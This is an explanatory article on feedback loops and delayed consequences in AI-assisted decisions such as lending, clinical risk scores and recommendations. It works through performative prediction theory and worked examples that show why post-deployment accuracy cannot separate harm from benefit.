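# Feedback loops and delayed consequences in AI-assisted decisions under uncertainty

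## How AI-assisted decisions form a loop, and what a snapshot leaves out

An AI-assisted decision is a choice in which a person, an organisation or an automated rule relies on an AI system's prediction or advice. Banks use such predictions to decide who gets a loan, hospitals to decide which patients get extra care after discharge, and courts to decide who waits for trial at home or in jail. Over 60% of the US population lives in places whose courts use risk scores, according to a 2019 count that Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) cite in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*.

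Many of these systems are simple by the standards of current AI. The European Central Bank reported in November 2025 that the 13 banks in its workshops used established machine-learning methods alongside traditional models for loan decisions, and that none used generative AI for credit scoring. It cautions against generalising from this small group. The problems described below do not depend much on the type of model, because they come from how people use predictions.

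In all of these uses, somebody acts on a prediction and the result arrives later, sometimes years later. The action can change the result, which results the organisation records, and how people behave the next time they encounter the system. A feedback loop is a process in which a system's outputs change the data, people or conditions that later shape its inputs. Someone who tests the system at a single moment can miss these changes, and may rate it highly while the process around it gets worse, or poorly when it is helping.

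### One loan, from application to retraining

Suppose a person asks a bank for an unsecured loan of €10,000. The bank has some facts about the applicant, such as income, debts and payment history, which modellers call features. A scoring model uses these features to estimate the probability of default, say 6%. A loan officer considers the estimate, the bank's lending rules and perhaps something the applicant mentioned in conversation, then approves the loan, refuses it or offers it at a higher interest rate.

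The bank then has to wait for the outcome. Under the Basel Framework, the international banking standards published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a borrower is in default once a material debt is more than 90 days overdue, or once the bank thinks full repayment is unlikely. When the outcome is known, the bank stores it with the original features as one row in the data it will use to train the next version of the model.

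That next version always lags because it is trained on old data. *The Credit Scoring Problem*, an online textbook chapter, describes a typical arrangement in which the bank judges each loan 12 months after the application and trains its model on loans from a one- to two-year period that ended 18 months ago. The newest training loan is therefore a year and a half old, and the oldest may be three and a half.

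Feedback delay is the time between a decision and when anyone can observe its outcome. For loans, it varies from borrower to borrower, and even a 12-month wait can be too short. *Can Focusing on Basel II Increase Your Bank’s Bad Debt?*, a blog post from the credit-scoring company FICO, describes a bank where 2.5% of unsecured loans had gone bad after 12 months, 4.5% after 18 and 5.5% after 24. The bank's model used outcomes only up to month 12, so it counted more than half of the loans that went bad within 24 months as good.

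### Where the loop can close

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, sorted feedback loops into five types according to which part of the process the decision affects. They borrowed their vocabulary from dynamical systems theory, where a system is closed-loop if its outputs feed back into it and open-loop if they don't. The five types cover the cases in the 24 papers they reviewed, and all five can occur in lending.

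A decision can affect later data as early as the application stage. If a bank refuses most applicants from one district, people there may stop applying, which changes who gets scored. This is a *sampling* loop. In an *individual* loop, the decision changes the borrower's real ability to repay. A loan that pays for a work van may raise someone's income, and a loan on bad terms may ruin them. In a *feature* loop, the decision changes the recorded signs of that ability. Repayment raises a credit score and default lowers it, and the next lender sees the new score whether or not the person's underlying finances have changed.

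In an *outcome* loop, the decision affects whether the borrower repays. The bank forecasts a high risk of default and charges a higher rate, and the larger instalments then contribute to a default. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) opens with this case. According to Pagan and colleagues, the loop closes only if the bank uses the outcome again, for instance to retrain the model. In the last type, the *model* loop, the decision determines what enters the training data. A refused applicant has no loan to repay or default on, so the bank cannot learn whether the refusal was right (the problem of selective labels).

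Some loops involve strategic behavior by the people being scored. An applicant who knows how the credit score works can open several credit lines to raise it without becoming any better able to repay. Pagan and colleagues call such loops adversarial, though the applicant may be doing nothing wrong.

A feedback loop can do harm, but it can also correct an error. Pagan and colleagues simulated a video platform with 1,000 users in two groups. In one run, users who received no recommendation left, and newcomers tended to come from whichever group was larger. The group with less interest in the recommended video shrank from 504 members to 89. In another run, the platform began by underestimating one group's interest, and the feature loop removed the error because each round added new, accurate evidence. The researchers specified how users behaved in both simulations, so the results show that these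 outcomes are possible but not how common they are.

Scotland's health service scores patients on their risk of emergency admission, and general practitioners can see the score and may step in to help. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, which describes the fourth version of the tool, lists this as a practical difficulty. Doctors already had the third version, so its scores may have influenced the admissions that the developers had to use to build the fourth.

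### Predictions, policies and luck

A prediction is an estimate, and a decision policy is the rule, formal or informal, that turns predictions and other information into actions. The simplest policy is a threshold, such as lending if the estimated probability of default, p, is below a cut-off t. If an applicant's estimated probability is 6%, a bank with a cut-off of 8% will approve the loan and a bank with a cut-off of 5% will refuse it, even if both use the same model.

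The cut-off depends on how much the bank stands to gain or lose. If it earns g on a loan that is repaid and loses L on one that defaults, and the probability of default is p, lending pays on average when (1 − p)g > pL, or p < g/(g + L). With a gain of €800 and a loss of €9,200, the break-even probability is 8%. Lending to the applicant with a 6% probability of default therefore has an expected profit of 0.94 × €800 − 0.06 × €9,200, or €200.

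People may not follow the policy that an AI tool recommends. In one pilot that Liu and colleagues describe, researchers randomly gave employment caseworkers access to a tool that recommended a programme for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored it, so even good recommendations could do little for the jobseekers.

Thresholds like this one treat each decision as if it stood alone. That is correct for a one-off decision, but in a sequence each choice also changes the situation in which the next one is made. Take a newcomer with no credit history and an estimated default risk of 10%. On the figures above, the bank expects to lose €200 on the loan, so it should refuse if it considers only that loan. But suppose that repayment would lower the borrower's estimated risk to 4%, and that the borrower would then return for a second loan of the same size. The bank expects to make €400 on the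 second loan and has a 90% chance of reaching it, so its expected gain over both loans is 0.9 × €400 − €200 = €160. Making the first loan is therefore the better decision once the second is taken into account.

Chance makes all of this harder to see. The applicant at 6% may default, and the bank would then lose €9,200 on a decision that was right given what it knew. Liu and colleagues point out that when people overrule a model, the outcome may likewise make their choice look wrong even though the odds favoured it at the time.

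A bank therefore can't learn much about a lending policy from one outcome, and even a hundred may be too few. Suppose one policy has a 6% default rate and earns an average of €200 a loan, while another has a 9% default rate and loses €100. Among 100 loans under the better policy, the bank should expect 6 defaults, with a standard deviation of about 2.4, so 9 defaults in a year would be unremarkable. Among 10,000 loans it should expect 600, with a standard deviation of about 24, so 900 would be a clear warning. This arithmetic assumes that borrowers default independently. In a recession they default together, so even 10,000 loans from a single year can mislead the bank about the policy.

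### What a snapshot measures

Most published performance figures for predictive models come from snapshot evaluations, which use data from one period or one fixed test set and do not follow the effects of using the model. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. They evaluated ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on data from 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. They counted a woman as high-risk if the model estimated her probability of malignancy at 10% or more.

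| Measure | Meaning | Result for ADNEX |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (AUC) | The chance that a random case with the outcome ranks above a random case without it; 0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect | 0.91, so the malignant tumour ranked higher in about 91 of 100 pairs |
| Calibration | Agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies | 434 malignant tumours against about 353 predicted, or 23% more |
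| Sensitivity | The share of cases with the outcome that the model flags | 414 of 434, or 95% |
| Specificity | The share of cases without the outcome that the model clears | 296 of 460, or 64% |

A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. AUC depends only on the order of the cases, so, as Van Calster and colleagues point out, dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, but women at very high risk would fall below the threshold for advanced surgery. Similarly, if a bank's model ranks borrowers well but halves every risk, an applicant whose true risk is 12% appears to have a risk of 6%, and the bank lends at a loss.

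In the ovarian example, the tumour is malignant or benign before the model runs, and the surgeon's decision can't change which. In lending, a default has not happened yet when the bank scores the applicant, and the bank's decision can affect whether it does. An AUC from last year's loans therefore measures how well the score ranked the people to whom the bank lent, on the terms it gave them, in that year's economy. The Basel Framework addresses part of this problem by requiring the lending standards behind a bank's data to closely match, or at least be comparable with, its current ones. The table has no figures for how the bank's officers will use the score, or for who will apply once people hear about its decisions.

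Test results can also go out of date when nobody has knowingly changed the system. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a deployed AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with some independence) whose performance changed between recorded releases. A firm that retested only after each release would have missed those changes.

### Three things that can get worse

People often say that a system has degraded without saying whether its predictions, decisions or outcomes got worse, though one can improve while another declines. Predictions get worse when they match events less closely than before, decisions when they become poorer choices given the information available, and outcomes when, for example, more people default or die, or fewer are in work.

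The bank's decisions can get worse even if the model's predictions stay just as accurate. Suppose the bank's borrowing costs rise, so that it earns €500 on a repaid loan instead of €800. The break-even risk of default falls from 8% to about 5%. If the bank doesn't lower its cut-off, it will keep approving applicants with a 6% risk of default and lose an average of €82 on each. If the economy is booming at the same time, defaults may fall and outcomes improve even though the bank is making worse decisions.

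Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome, making the prediction look wrong or right. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, a model predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and drugs, the patients stay stable, and the model appears to have exaggerated the danger. In the second, a model's low survival estimate leads doctors to withhold a form of life support, and the patient's death then makes the estimate look right. The mechanism requires only that doctors act on the prediction and that the treatment works.

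### Changes from outside and changes from within

A distribution shift is a change in the population, or in the relation between features and outcomes, since the model was trained. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish shifts with outside causes, such as a hospital's patients getting older, from shifts caused by the model's use, such as when a triage system changes which patients arrive and when. The second kind is the subject of research on performative prediction.

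Shifts from outside the loop can be large. *A Note on Recent Dynamics of Consumer Delinquency Rates* (Adams, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) reports that US delinquencies on credit cards and car loans fell to record lows during the pandemic, then climbed to levels last seen around the 2008 financial crisis. In the accompanying data (Federal Reserve, 2025), the share of car-loan balances at least 30 days overdue rose from 2.22% in June 2021 to 3.88% in September 2025. High car prices continue to strain borrowers, according to the note. A lender that had trained its model on 2021 loans would probably have underestimated the risks of 2025 even if its own decisions had affected nobody.

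When more borrowers default than a bank's model forecast, the bank cannot tell from its default rate alone whether outside conditions or its own interest rates are to blame, yet the sensible response depends on the cause. If the cause is car prices or unemployment, retraining the model on recent loans should help. If the bank's rates pushed borrowers into default, retraining will build those defaults into the borrowers' estimated risk and so raise their rates again. Comparison with other lenders can help identify the cause, since a downturn should raise their default rates too. A rise confined to the borrowers whom the bank charged most would suggest that its pricing is responsible, though hard times also tend to hit the riskiest borrowers first.

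## How a deployed model changes what it predicts

If a bank keeps retraining its model on defaults that its own interest rates helped cause, rates and defaults could keep rising, or they could settle after a few rounds. Researchers who study performative prediction have worked out conditions for each outcome.

A prediction is performative if deploying the model changes the distribution of what it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the name to the philosophy of language, where someone who says "I promise" performs an act rather than describing one. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the idea into machine learning and introduced the mathematics.

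### The distribution map

In ordinary training, a developer assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution, whichever model is in use. Perdomo and colleagues replaced that distribution with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of features and outcomes that results when people act on a model with parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. A bank will see a different mix of applicants and defaults with a strict model than with a lenient one.

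A loss function scores each prediction, for example by the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the data that its own use brings about:

PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on data from D(θ)

A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk of all available models. A *performatively stable* model is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. A model can be either one without being the other.

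Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining. Perdomo and colleagues analysed an idealised version, *repeated risk minimisation*, in which the developer deploys a model, collects the resulting data, fits the best model to those data, and repeats. If this process converges, it converges to a stable model. A bank can check whether its model is stable by retraining on one round of its own data and seeing whether the model changes. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that optimality is much harder to check, because the bank would have to know what would have happened under every other model it might have used.

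### A coin that responds to the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the model forecasts heads with probability 1/2 + θX. The real chance of heads is 1/2 + μX + εθX, where μ is the feature's own effect and ε is how strongly the forecast pulls the outcome towards itself. If μ and ε are both 0.2 and X = +1, the coin comes up heads 70% of the time before anyone deploys a model.

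A developer who trains on those early data gets θ = 0.2, a forecast of 70%, which matches the data exactly. But deploying the model raises the real chance of heads to 74%. Retraining gives θ = 0.24, a forecast of 74%, and deploying the new model raises the real chance to 74.8%. Each round follows the rule θ(t+1) = μ + εθ(t), and the sequence 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 approaches the stable point μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, where the forecast and the real chance of heads are both 75%.

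The stable model has a lower expected loss than the first one, but not the lowest possible. For this coin, the performative risk is PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is smallest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.333.

| Model | θ | Forecast of heads when X = +1 | Actual frequency | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before deployment | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
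| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The optimal model has a lower loss than the stable model even though its forecasts are off by almost 7 percentage points. The loss is the squared error in the forecast plus the randomness left in the coin, which is p(1 − p) if p is the real chance of heads. Exaggerating the forecast adds 0.0044 to the optimal model's loss. But it also moves the real chance of heads further from 50%, which makes the outcome easier to predict and reduces the randomness from 0.1875 under the stable model to 0.1789.

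That may be bad for the people concerned. Suppose heads means default, and 80% of borrowers have X = +1. If the model forecasts a 50% chance of default for everybody, the loss is 0.25 and 62% of borrowers default. The optimal model lowers the loss to 0.183, but 66% default. If heads meant repayment, the same increase would be welcome, and the losses would be unchanged.

The stable model's forecasts match the outcomes, so its developers see no error to correct. But the forecast itself adds 5 of the 75 percentage points. The other 70 would have been there anyway, and the developers can't separate the two using data from that model alone.

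A forecast can also make the outcome it predicts less likely, as when a school helps the students whom a model marks as likely to drop out. With ε = −0.2, retraining gives 0.2, 0.16, 0.168 and settles near 0.167. The forecast of 66.7% is then accurate, but only because the school helps these students. Without that help, 70% would drop out.

### When retraining settles down

In the coin example with ε = 0.2, each round of retraining shrinks the distance to the stable point to a fifth of what it was, from 0.05 to 0.01 to 0.002. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated risk minimisation always converges to a single stable model if

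εβ/γ < 1

The first symbol, ε, is the sensitivity of the population, which is how far the distribution of the data can move when the parameters change by one unit. This movement is measured by the earth mover's distance, roughly the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other. The second, β, is the smoothness of the loss, which limits how sharply its slope changes as the data or the parameters change. The third, γ, is the loss's strong convexity, or minimum curvature. If the loss is a steep bowl, γ is large and the best model is clearly defined, but in a nearly flat bowl, a small change in the data can move the best model a long way.

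The proof combines two bounds. If two models differ by some distance, the distributions they produce differ by at most ε times that distance. If two distributions differ by some distance, the best models for them differ by at most β/γ times that distance. One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is below 1, repeated retraining converges to the same model from any starting point.

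If it is 1 or more, retraining may still converge, but it isn't guaranteed to. One of their examples has no stable model. In it, the model makes a single forecast θ for everybody, and the event happens only if θ is below 1/2. A traffic app would be in this position if its jam warnings always diverted enough drivers to prevent the jam. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 forever. Each new model fits the last round's data perfectly and is completely wrong about the next round. A constant forecast of 1/2 would have a quarter of the loss.

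Even when the condition holds, convergence can take a long time. If each round halves the remaining distance to the stable model, four rounds remove over 90% of the original distance. If each round removes only a tenth of what remains, passing 90% takes 22 rounds, and a bank that waits 12 months to judge its loans would need at least 22 years.

Errors in retraining add up in a similar way. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) covers several organisations that retrain at once. If each round multiplies distances by at most α, and each retraining misses its target by at most η, the models end up within η/(1 − α) of equilibrium. With α = 0.9, that limit is ten times the maximum error of a single round.

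Reaching a stable model is more useful when it is close to the optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues showed that the distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is how fast the loss can change with the data, so the two are nearly the same when people respond only weakly. When people respond strongly, the two can be far apart. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite worst cases in which the stable model has the highest performative risk of any model.

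### Populations that respond slowly

The distribution map describes the data after everyone has finished reacting to the model. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that traffic may settle within hours of a change in routing advice, whereas loan applicants may take years to learn how a new model treats them. A test soon after deployment therefore measures the data while people are still reacting.

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the data depend on the previous period's data as well as on the current model. In one version, the population moves a fraction δ of the way towards its final response in each period:

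d(t) = (1 − δ)d(t−1) + δD(θ)

Suppose the coin responds like this, with δ = 0.25 per quarter, and the developer keeps the first model, which forecasts 70%. The frequency of heads will eventually reach 74%, but it is only 71% after one quarter and 72.7% after a year. A developer who tests after one quarter finds an error of one percentage point and may conclude that the forecast hardly affects the coin. Brown and colleagues instead judge a model by its long-run loss, which is its loss once the population has settled.

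Slow responses can also make unstable retraining look safe. In another of Brown and colleagues' examples, the outcome in each period is 1 plus ε times the previous outcome plus ε times the model's forecast. If ε is 0.6, raising the forecast by 1 raises the next outcome by 0.6, and since β equals γ here, the original condition seems to hold. But part of each increase carries over to the next period, so the full effect is 0.6/(1 − 0.6) = 1.5. Each retraining then changes the forecast by 1.2 times as much as the last. Brown and colleagues proved convergence under the stricter condition ε(1 + β/γ) < 1, which here requires ε to be below 0.5.

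They also simulated loan applicants who adjust their features to get better scores. They made three copies of data on 18,357 people to represent groups that reacted to the current model, one round late, and two rounds late. At a medium strength of response, the fastest group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the slowest over the first ten rounds. Unless the responses were very strong, accuracy reached a high level well before the model stopped changing, so anyone watching only accuracy would have concluded too early that the process had settled.

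### Worlds that also drift for outside reasons

A real bank faces both kinds of change at once: borrowers respond to its model while car prices and unemployment move on their own. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, put both into one formula:

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t)D(θ) + α_t P_t

P_t is the part of the data at time t that would be the same under any model, and α_t is its share of the data. Only the rest of the data responds to the model, so the condition for convergence becomes easier to meet. It requires εβ/γ times (1 − α) to be below 1, where α is the smallest value of α_t over the period. If εβ/γ is 1.5, for example, an α of 40% is enough.

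However, the stable model now moves from one period to the next. Lee and Zrnic compared the retrained models' loss with that of each period's stable model, and proved that the total excess loss depends on how far the stable model moves. Retraining fits the previous period's data, so it works well when the outside world changes slowly and poorly when it changes abruptly.

A simulation with artificial responses, based on credit-card records of 30,000 people, showed the same pattern. Retraining did worse with a larger outside part when that part changed at random in every round, but better when it stayed fixed. A lender would therefore need to know how steady outside conditions are as well as how much they matter.

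These results concern how well retraining keeps up with the stable model, which may not be the optimal one. Lee and Zrnic analyse methods that use experiments to get closer to the optimum. One deploys two slightly different models, in practice to two halves of the population, and uses the difference in loss to decide which way to adjust the parameters.

### Strong feedback and stable signals

The results so far need the model's influence to be fairly weak. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studied what happens when it is strong. In his example, a platform predicts how long visitors will watch a video. The watch time depends partly on the video's quality and partly on how prominently the platform displays it, which in turn depends on the prediction. Hardt calls the first part a stable signal, because no model affects it, and writes the average outcome as

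a × signal + b × prediction

If b is 1 or more, plain retraining never settles. Hardt's remedy is regularisation, a penalty δ on large predictions that developers normally use to stop a model from fitting noise. Each round then gives

new prediction = (a × signal + b × old prediction)/(1 + δ)

This converges whenever |b| < 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty ensures convergence however strong the feedback is. The predictions settle at a/(1 + δ − b) times the signal. If b is positive and the same for all videos, the platform ends up ranking them by quality, even if display matters far more than quality does.

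The ranking is right, but the predicted values may be wrong. If a = 1, b = 2 and δ = 4, the predictions settle at one third of the signal while actual watch times are five thirds of it, so each prediction is one fifth of the actual watch time. This is harmless if the platform only needs a ranking. But a bank that compared such predictions with a cut-off of 8% would approve borrowers whose real risk was as high as 40%.

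Hardt also shows how to recover the strength of the feedback from three successive models. In the coin example, which has no penalty, θ rises by 0.04 and then by 0.008. The ratio of the second change to the first is 0.2, which is ε. A developer who has kept the old models can therefore detect an influence that would not show up in the stable model's own data. The method fails if outside conditions change between rounds, because the changes in θ then have more than one cause.

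The ranking result also requires feedback to be equally strong for every item. Suppose there is no penalty and a = 1, and a video of quality 1.0 gets no boost from its prediction, while one of quality 0.9 has a feedback strength of 0.5. Hardt's formula for unequal feedback gives final predictions of 1.0 and 1.8. The platform would rank the worse video first, and the resulting watch times would match that ranking. The proof also assumes that every kind of case keeps appearing in the data, which isn't true for a bank that learns only from the applicants it accepts.

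### Language models retrained on model-shaped data

Hardt treats language models as another case of the same process. Developers train them to predict the next token in large amounts of text, some of which now comes from earlier models. Let λ be the generated share of the training data and P* the distribution of tokens in the rest, which Hardt takes to be high-quality real data. Retraining then turns the model's distribution P into (1 − λ)P* + λP. After t rounds, the remaining error is λ^t times the original error. Even if 90% of the data is generated, about 35% of the error is left after 10 rounds and less than 10% after 22. If all of it is generated, retraining leaves the model and its errors unchanged.

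This is more reassuring than earlier research on "model collapse", in which models degenerated after repeated training on generated text. But Hardt's calculation assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit in every round, so it leaves out the sampling errors that build up in actual training. It also assumes that the real data are independent of the models. Text drafted with a chatbot is not independent, so the share of independent data may be smaller than developers think.

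The reassurance is even weaker for developers who keep their old data, as Hardt notes they usually do. The error then shrinks only in proportion to t^(−s), where t is the number of rounds and s is the fresh share of each new batch. If s is one half, cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many rounds. If s is 10%, it takes ten billion times as many. In practice, these developers depend on the quality of the original pool, which had little error to remove if people wrote nearly all of it.

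### How realistic the assumptions are

Perdomo and colleagues assume a fixed distribution map, so the same model produces the same data whenever somebody deploys it. Lee and Zrnic relax this by adding outside drift, and Brown and colleagues by adding memory, but both still rely on a fixed rule for how people respond. Brown and colleagues concede that an institution has no clear way to verify that such a rule exists, let alone measure how sensitive it is. They suggest reading their theorems as conditional claims that retraining is sensible if the world does not react too strongly. The map also takes the model's parameters as input, whereas borrowers usually see only a decision or a score.

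Cut-offs can also violate the theory's requirement that small changes in the model have small effects on the data, because a tiny change in a score can turn an approval into a refusal. With many applicants and widely spread scores, these jumps may average out. Farina and Perdomo regard them as a serious obstacle in medicine and education, where people often use a threshold to decide whom to help.

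The assumption of strong convexity is easier to defend for simple models. Farina and Perdomo point out that the two most common loss functions, squared loss and log loss, don't satisfy it for every data point. But Lee and Zrnic need it only for the average loss, and developers can obtain it by adding a penalty on large parameters. The regularised logistic regression many lenders use can therefore satisfy the assumption. Large neural networks generally can't, because their losses are not convex in the parameters.

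Farina and Perdomo avoided most of these assumptions. They take the series of models that an online learning algorithm produces and deploy one of them at random each time. The algorithm must have "no regret", meaning that over time its average loss is hardly worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. They proved that such a mixture becomes stable no matter how people respond. In the example where forecasts alternate between 1 and 0, retraining on all past rounds instead of only the latest one brings θ closer and closer to 1/2, the optimal value.

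The guarantee is broad, but it covers only stability, meaning that no single model would have fitted the resulting data better on average. The models may still have made the population worse off. A lender might also struggle to explain why different models scored two identical applicants.

### How large the effects are

Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has measured a whole distribution map from real deployments. An organisation would have to deploy many models and record what followed each time, which they say could be very expensive or even unethical. The credit experiments described above all combine real records with invented responses, so although they can confirm that the mathematics works, a lender can't use them to find out whether its own εβ/γ is 0.1 or 2.

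There is better evidence that algorithms change behaviour at all. *New tab page recommendations cause a strong suppression of exploratory web browsing* (2018) used a Firefox extension to switch participants between versions of the new tab page, and found that recommended links strongly reduced exploration. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) re-ordered the posts in people's feeds on X and found a change in how they felt about political opponents. Neither experiment followed these effects through a round of retraining, so they support only one part of the feedback loop, that people respond to what an algorithm shows them.

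There is less evidence on risk scores. Farina and Perdomo cite a study of Wisconsin's public schools as showing that students whose predicted chance of graduating fell just below the cut-off for help were more likely to graduate than those just above it, but they don't say by how much. The state ran its dropout warning system from 2012 to 2023. According to Liu and colleagues, it didn't tell schools how to act on the scores and didn't systematically record what they did. Even if the scores helped students graduate, these records can't show which actions helped.

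## Why accuracy after deployment cannot separate harm from benefit

When a school or hospital starts using a risk score, the easiest way to check it is to wait for the outcomes and see whether the predictions still match them. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) report that US and European medicines regulators seem to have mostly this kind of monitoring in mind, and show that it can't distinguish a harmful use of a model from a beneficial one. A model's AUC can rise because patients die who would otherwise have lived, and it can fall because doctors prevent the events the model predicts.

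### When accuracy rises because patients do worse

Van Amsterdam and colleagues start with a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients. Because the treatment has side effects, experts advise giving it to fewer people. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and it reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the best chances, for whom the side effects seem worth bearing. Fast-growing tumours kill sooner, but they also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre treats the patients who gain least and turns away those who would gain most.

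Suppose the centre has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 60% of the slow-growing group and 40% of the fast-growing group survive for six months. Once the centre withholds radiotherapy from the fast-growing group, their survival falls to 20%, so 20 more people die within six months.

The AUC is the share of pairs, each made up of one survivor and one patient who died, that the model ranks correctly, with ties counting as half. Before the change, 60% of the survivors had slow-growing tumours and 60% of the patients who died had fast-growing ones, so the model ranked 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of pairs correctly. Another 48% were ties because both patients had the same kind of tumour. The AUC was therefore 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60. After the change, 75% of the survivors had slow-growing tumours and two-thirds of the patients who died had fast-growing ones.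 The model then ranked 50% of pairs correctly and tied on 42%, which raised the AUC to 0.71.

### When accuracy falls because patients do better

Suppose no patients at a clinic are taking a preventive heart drug. A model correctly estimates that 100 of them have a 40% risk of a heart attack and another 100 have a 10% risk. The clinic gives the drug to the high-risk group and halves their risk to 20%. Heart attacks fall from 50 to 30, but the model's AUC also falls, from 0.70 to 0.60, because the two groups' risks are now closer together and the patients are harder to rank.

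| | Cancer centre (survival) | Heart clinic (heart attacks) |
|---|---|---|
| Group whose treatment stays the same | 60% before, 60% after | 10% before, 10% after |
| Group whose treatment changes | 40% before, 20% after | 40% before, 20% after |
| Result among 200 patients | 20 more deaths | 20 fewer heart attacks |
| AUC | 0.60 before, 0.71 after | 0.70 before, 0.60 after |

A manager who looked only at the AUC would keep the cancer model and scrap the heart model. For this reason, van Amsterdam and colleagues think some disappointing field results may be worth re-examining. Their example is a 2021 study that found low accuracy in a widely used sepsis alarm. The alarm may have worked poorly in new hospitals, but an alarm that prompted effective treatment could also have scored badly.

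### What a change in AUC can mean

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model *self-fulfilling* if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and *harmful* to a group if that group's outcomes are worse than they were under the earlier treatment policy. The cancer model is both, while the heart model is neither, and they call cases like the heart model "beneficial self-defeating". Strictly, "self-fulfilling" describes a model together with a cut-off, because the same model with another cut-off would lead doctors to treat different people.

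Their results rest on a deliberately simple setting. The model uses one feature with two values, such as fast or slow tumour growth. The earlier policy treated everyone or no one, and the new one treats only the group with the higher predicted probability. The mix of patients stays the same. Only one group's treatment can then change, and the AUC rises if the gap between the groups widens and falls if it narrows. Whether a wider gap is good news depends on who moved:

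| Whom the model selects for treatment | Earlier policy | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

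The cancer centre, in the top row, stopped treating the patients with the worse prognosis, so the gap could widen only if those patients did even worse. The heart clinic, in the bottom row, started giving its high-risk patients a treatment, and the gap narrowed because the treatment worked.

Two organisations can have identical data after deployment even though one has harmed its patients and the other has helped them. Suppose radiotherapy adds 20 percentage points to survival in both tumour groups, and a second cancer centre has never offered it. Survival there is 40% for slow-growing tumours and 20% for fast-growing ones. The centre then adopts the same model and gives radiotherapy to the slow-growing group, whose survival rises to 60%. Both centres now have survival rates of 60% and 20% and an AUC of 0.71, but the first has 20 more deaths than before and the second has 20 fewer. Nobody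 could tell which centre had done harm without knowing what each did before it had the model.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that, if a treatment helps everybody at least a little, reserving it for patients with a good prognosis never lowers the model's AUC, while giving it to high-risk patients who previously went without always lowers it. A preventive programme that works in this setting will therefore always lower its own model's AUC. Both results hold however accurate the model was on historical data, so even an excellent validation study can't show that the new policy will help.

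They also calculated outcomes for a range of baseline risks and treatment effects. They found harmful self-fulfilling models even when treatment effects were not extreme and the two groups did not differ greatly in how much they benefited. In some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1, but the size of the rise is a poor guide to the size of the harm. If only 20 of the cancer centre's 200 patients had fast-growing tumours, the same fall in their survival from 40% to 20% would raise the AUC only from 0.54 to 0.57.

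The table is hard to use in a real hospital because doctors rarely treat everyone or no one. If they treated some patients in each group before the hospital deployed the model, treatment may change in both groups. The gap could then widen because one group improved or because the other got worse. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave such cases to later work. They offer the table as a way to look for past harm from models that hospitals deployed without a proper evaluation, and they don't recommend it for evaluating new models.

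### Calibration before and after deployment

Calibration is more informative. Both models in the examples were well calibrated at first, but each later predicted a 40% chance of the outcome for a group in which it occurred in 20%. Such a shortfall suggests harm if the predicted outcome is survival and benefit if it is a heart attack. Comparing predictions with outcomes group by group can therefore distinguish harm from benefit, provided that we know which outcome is desirable and nothing else has changed.

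A theorem of van Amsterdam and colleagues follows from the same comparison. If a model is calibrated on historical data, its prediction for each group equals that group's outcome rate under the old policy. If it is also calibrated after deployment, the prediction equals the rate under the new policy, so the two rates must be equal. For every group, either the treatment didn't change or the change had no effect on the outcome rate. A model that is calibrated both before and after deployment is therefore useless for deciding whom to treat.

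On this argument, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment probably wasn't needed, unless some outside change happened to cancel its effect. Many developers would nonetheless present such calibration as proof of success.

A model can also stay calibrated while its use harms some patients. A model with many features gives the same prediction to different kinds of patients, and harm to some can offset benefit to others. Suppose doctors start treating everyone with a predicted survival of 40%, and the treatment raises survival by 20 percentage points in half of them and lowers it by 20 points in the rest. Overall survival in this group is still 40%, so the model still appears calibrated. Detecting the harm requires splitting the patients by the feature that determines whether the treatment helps or harms them.

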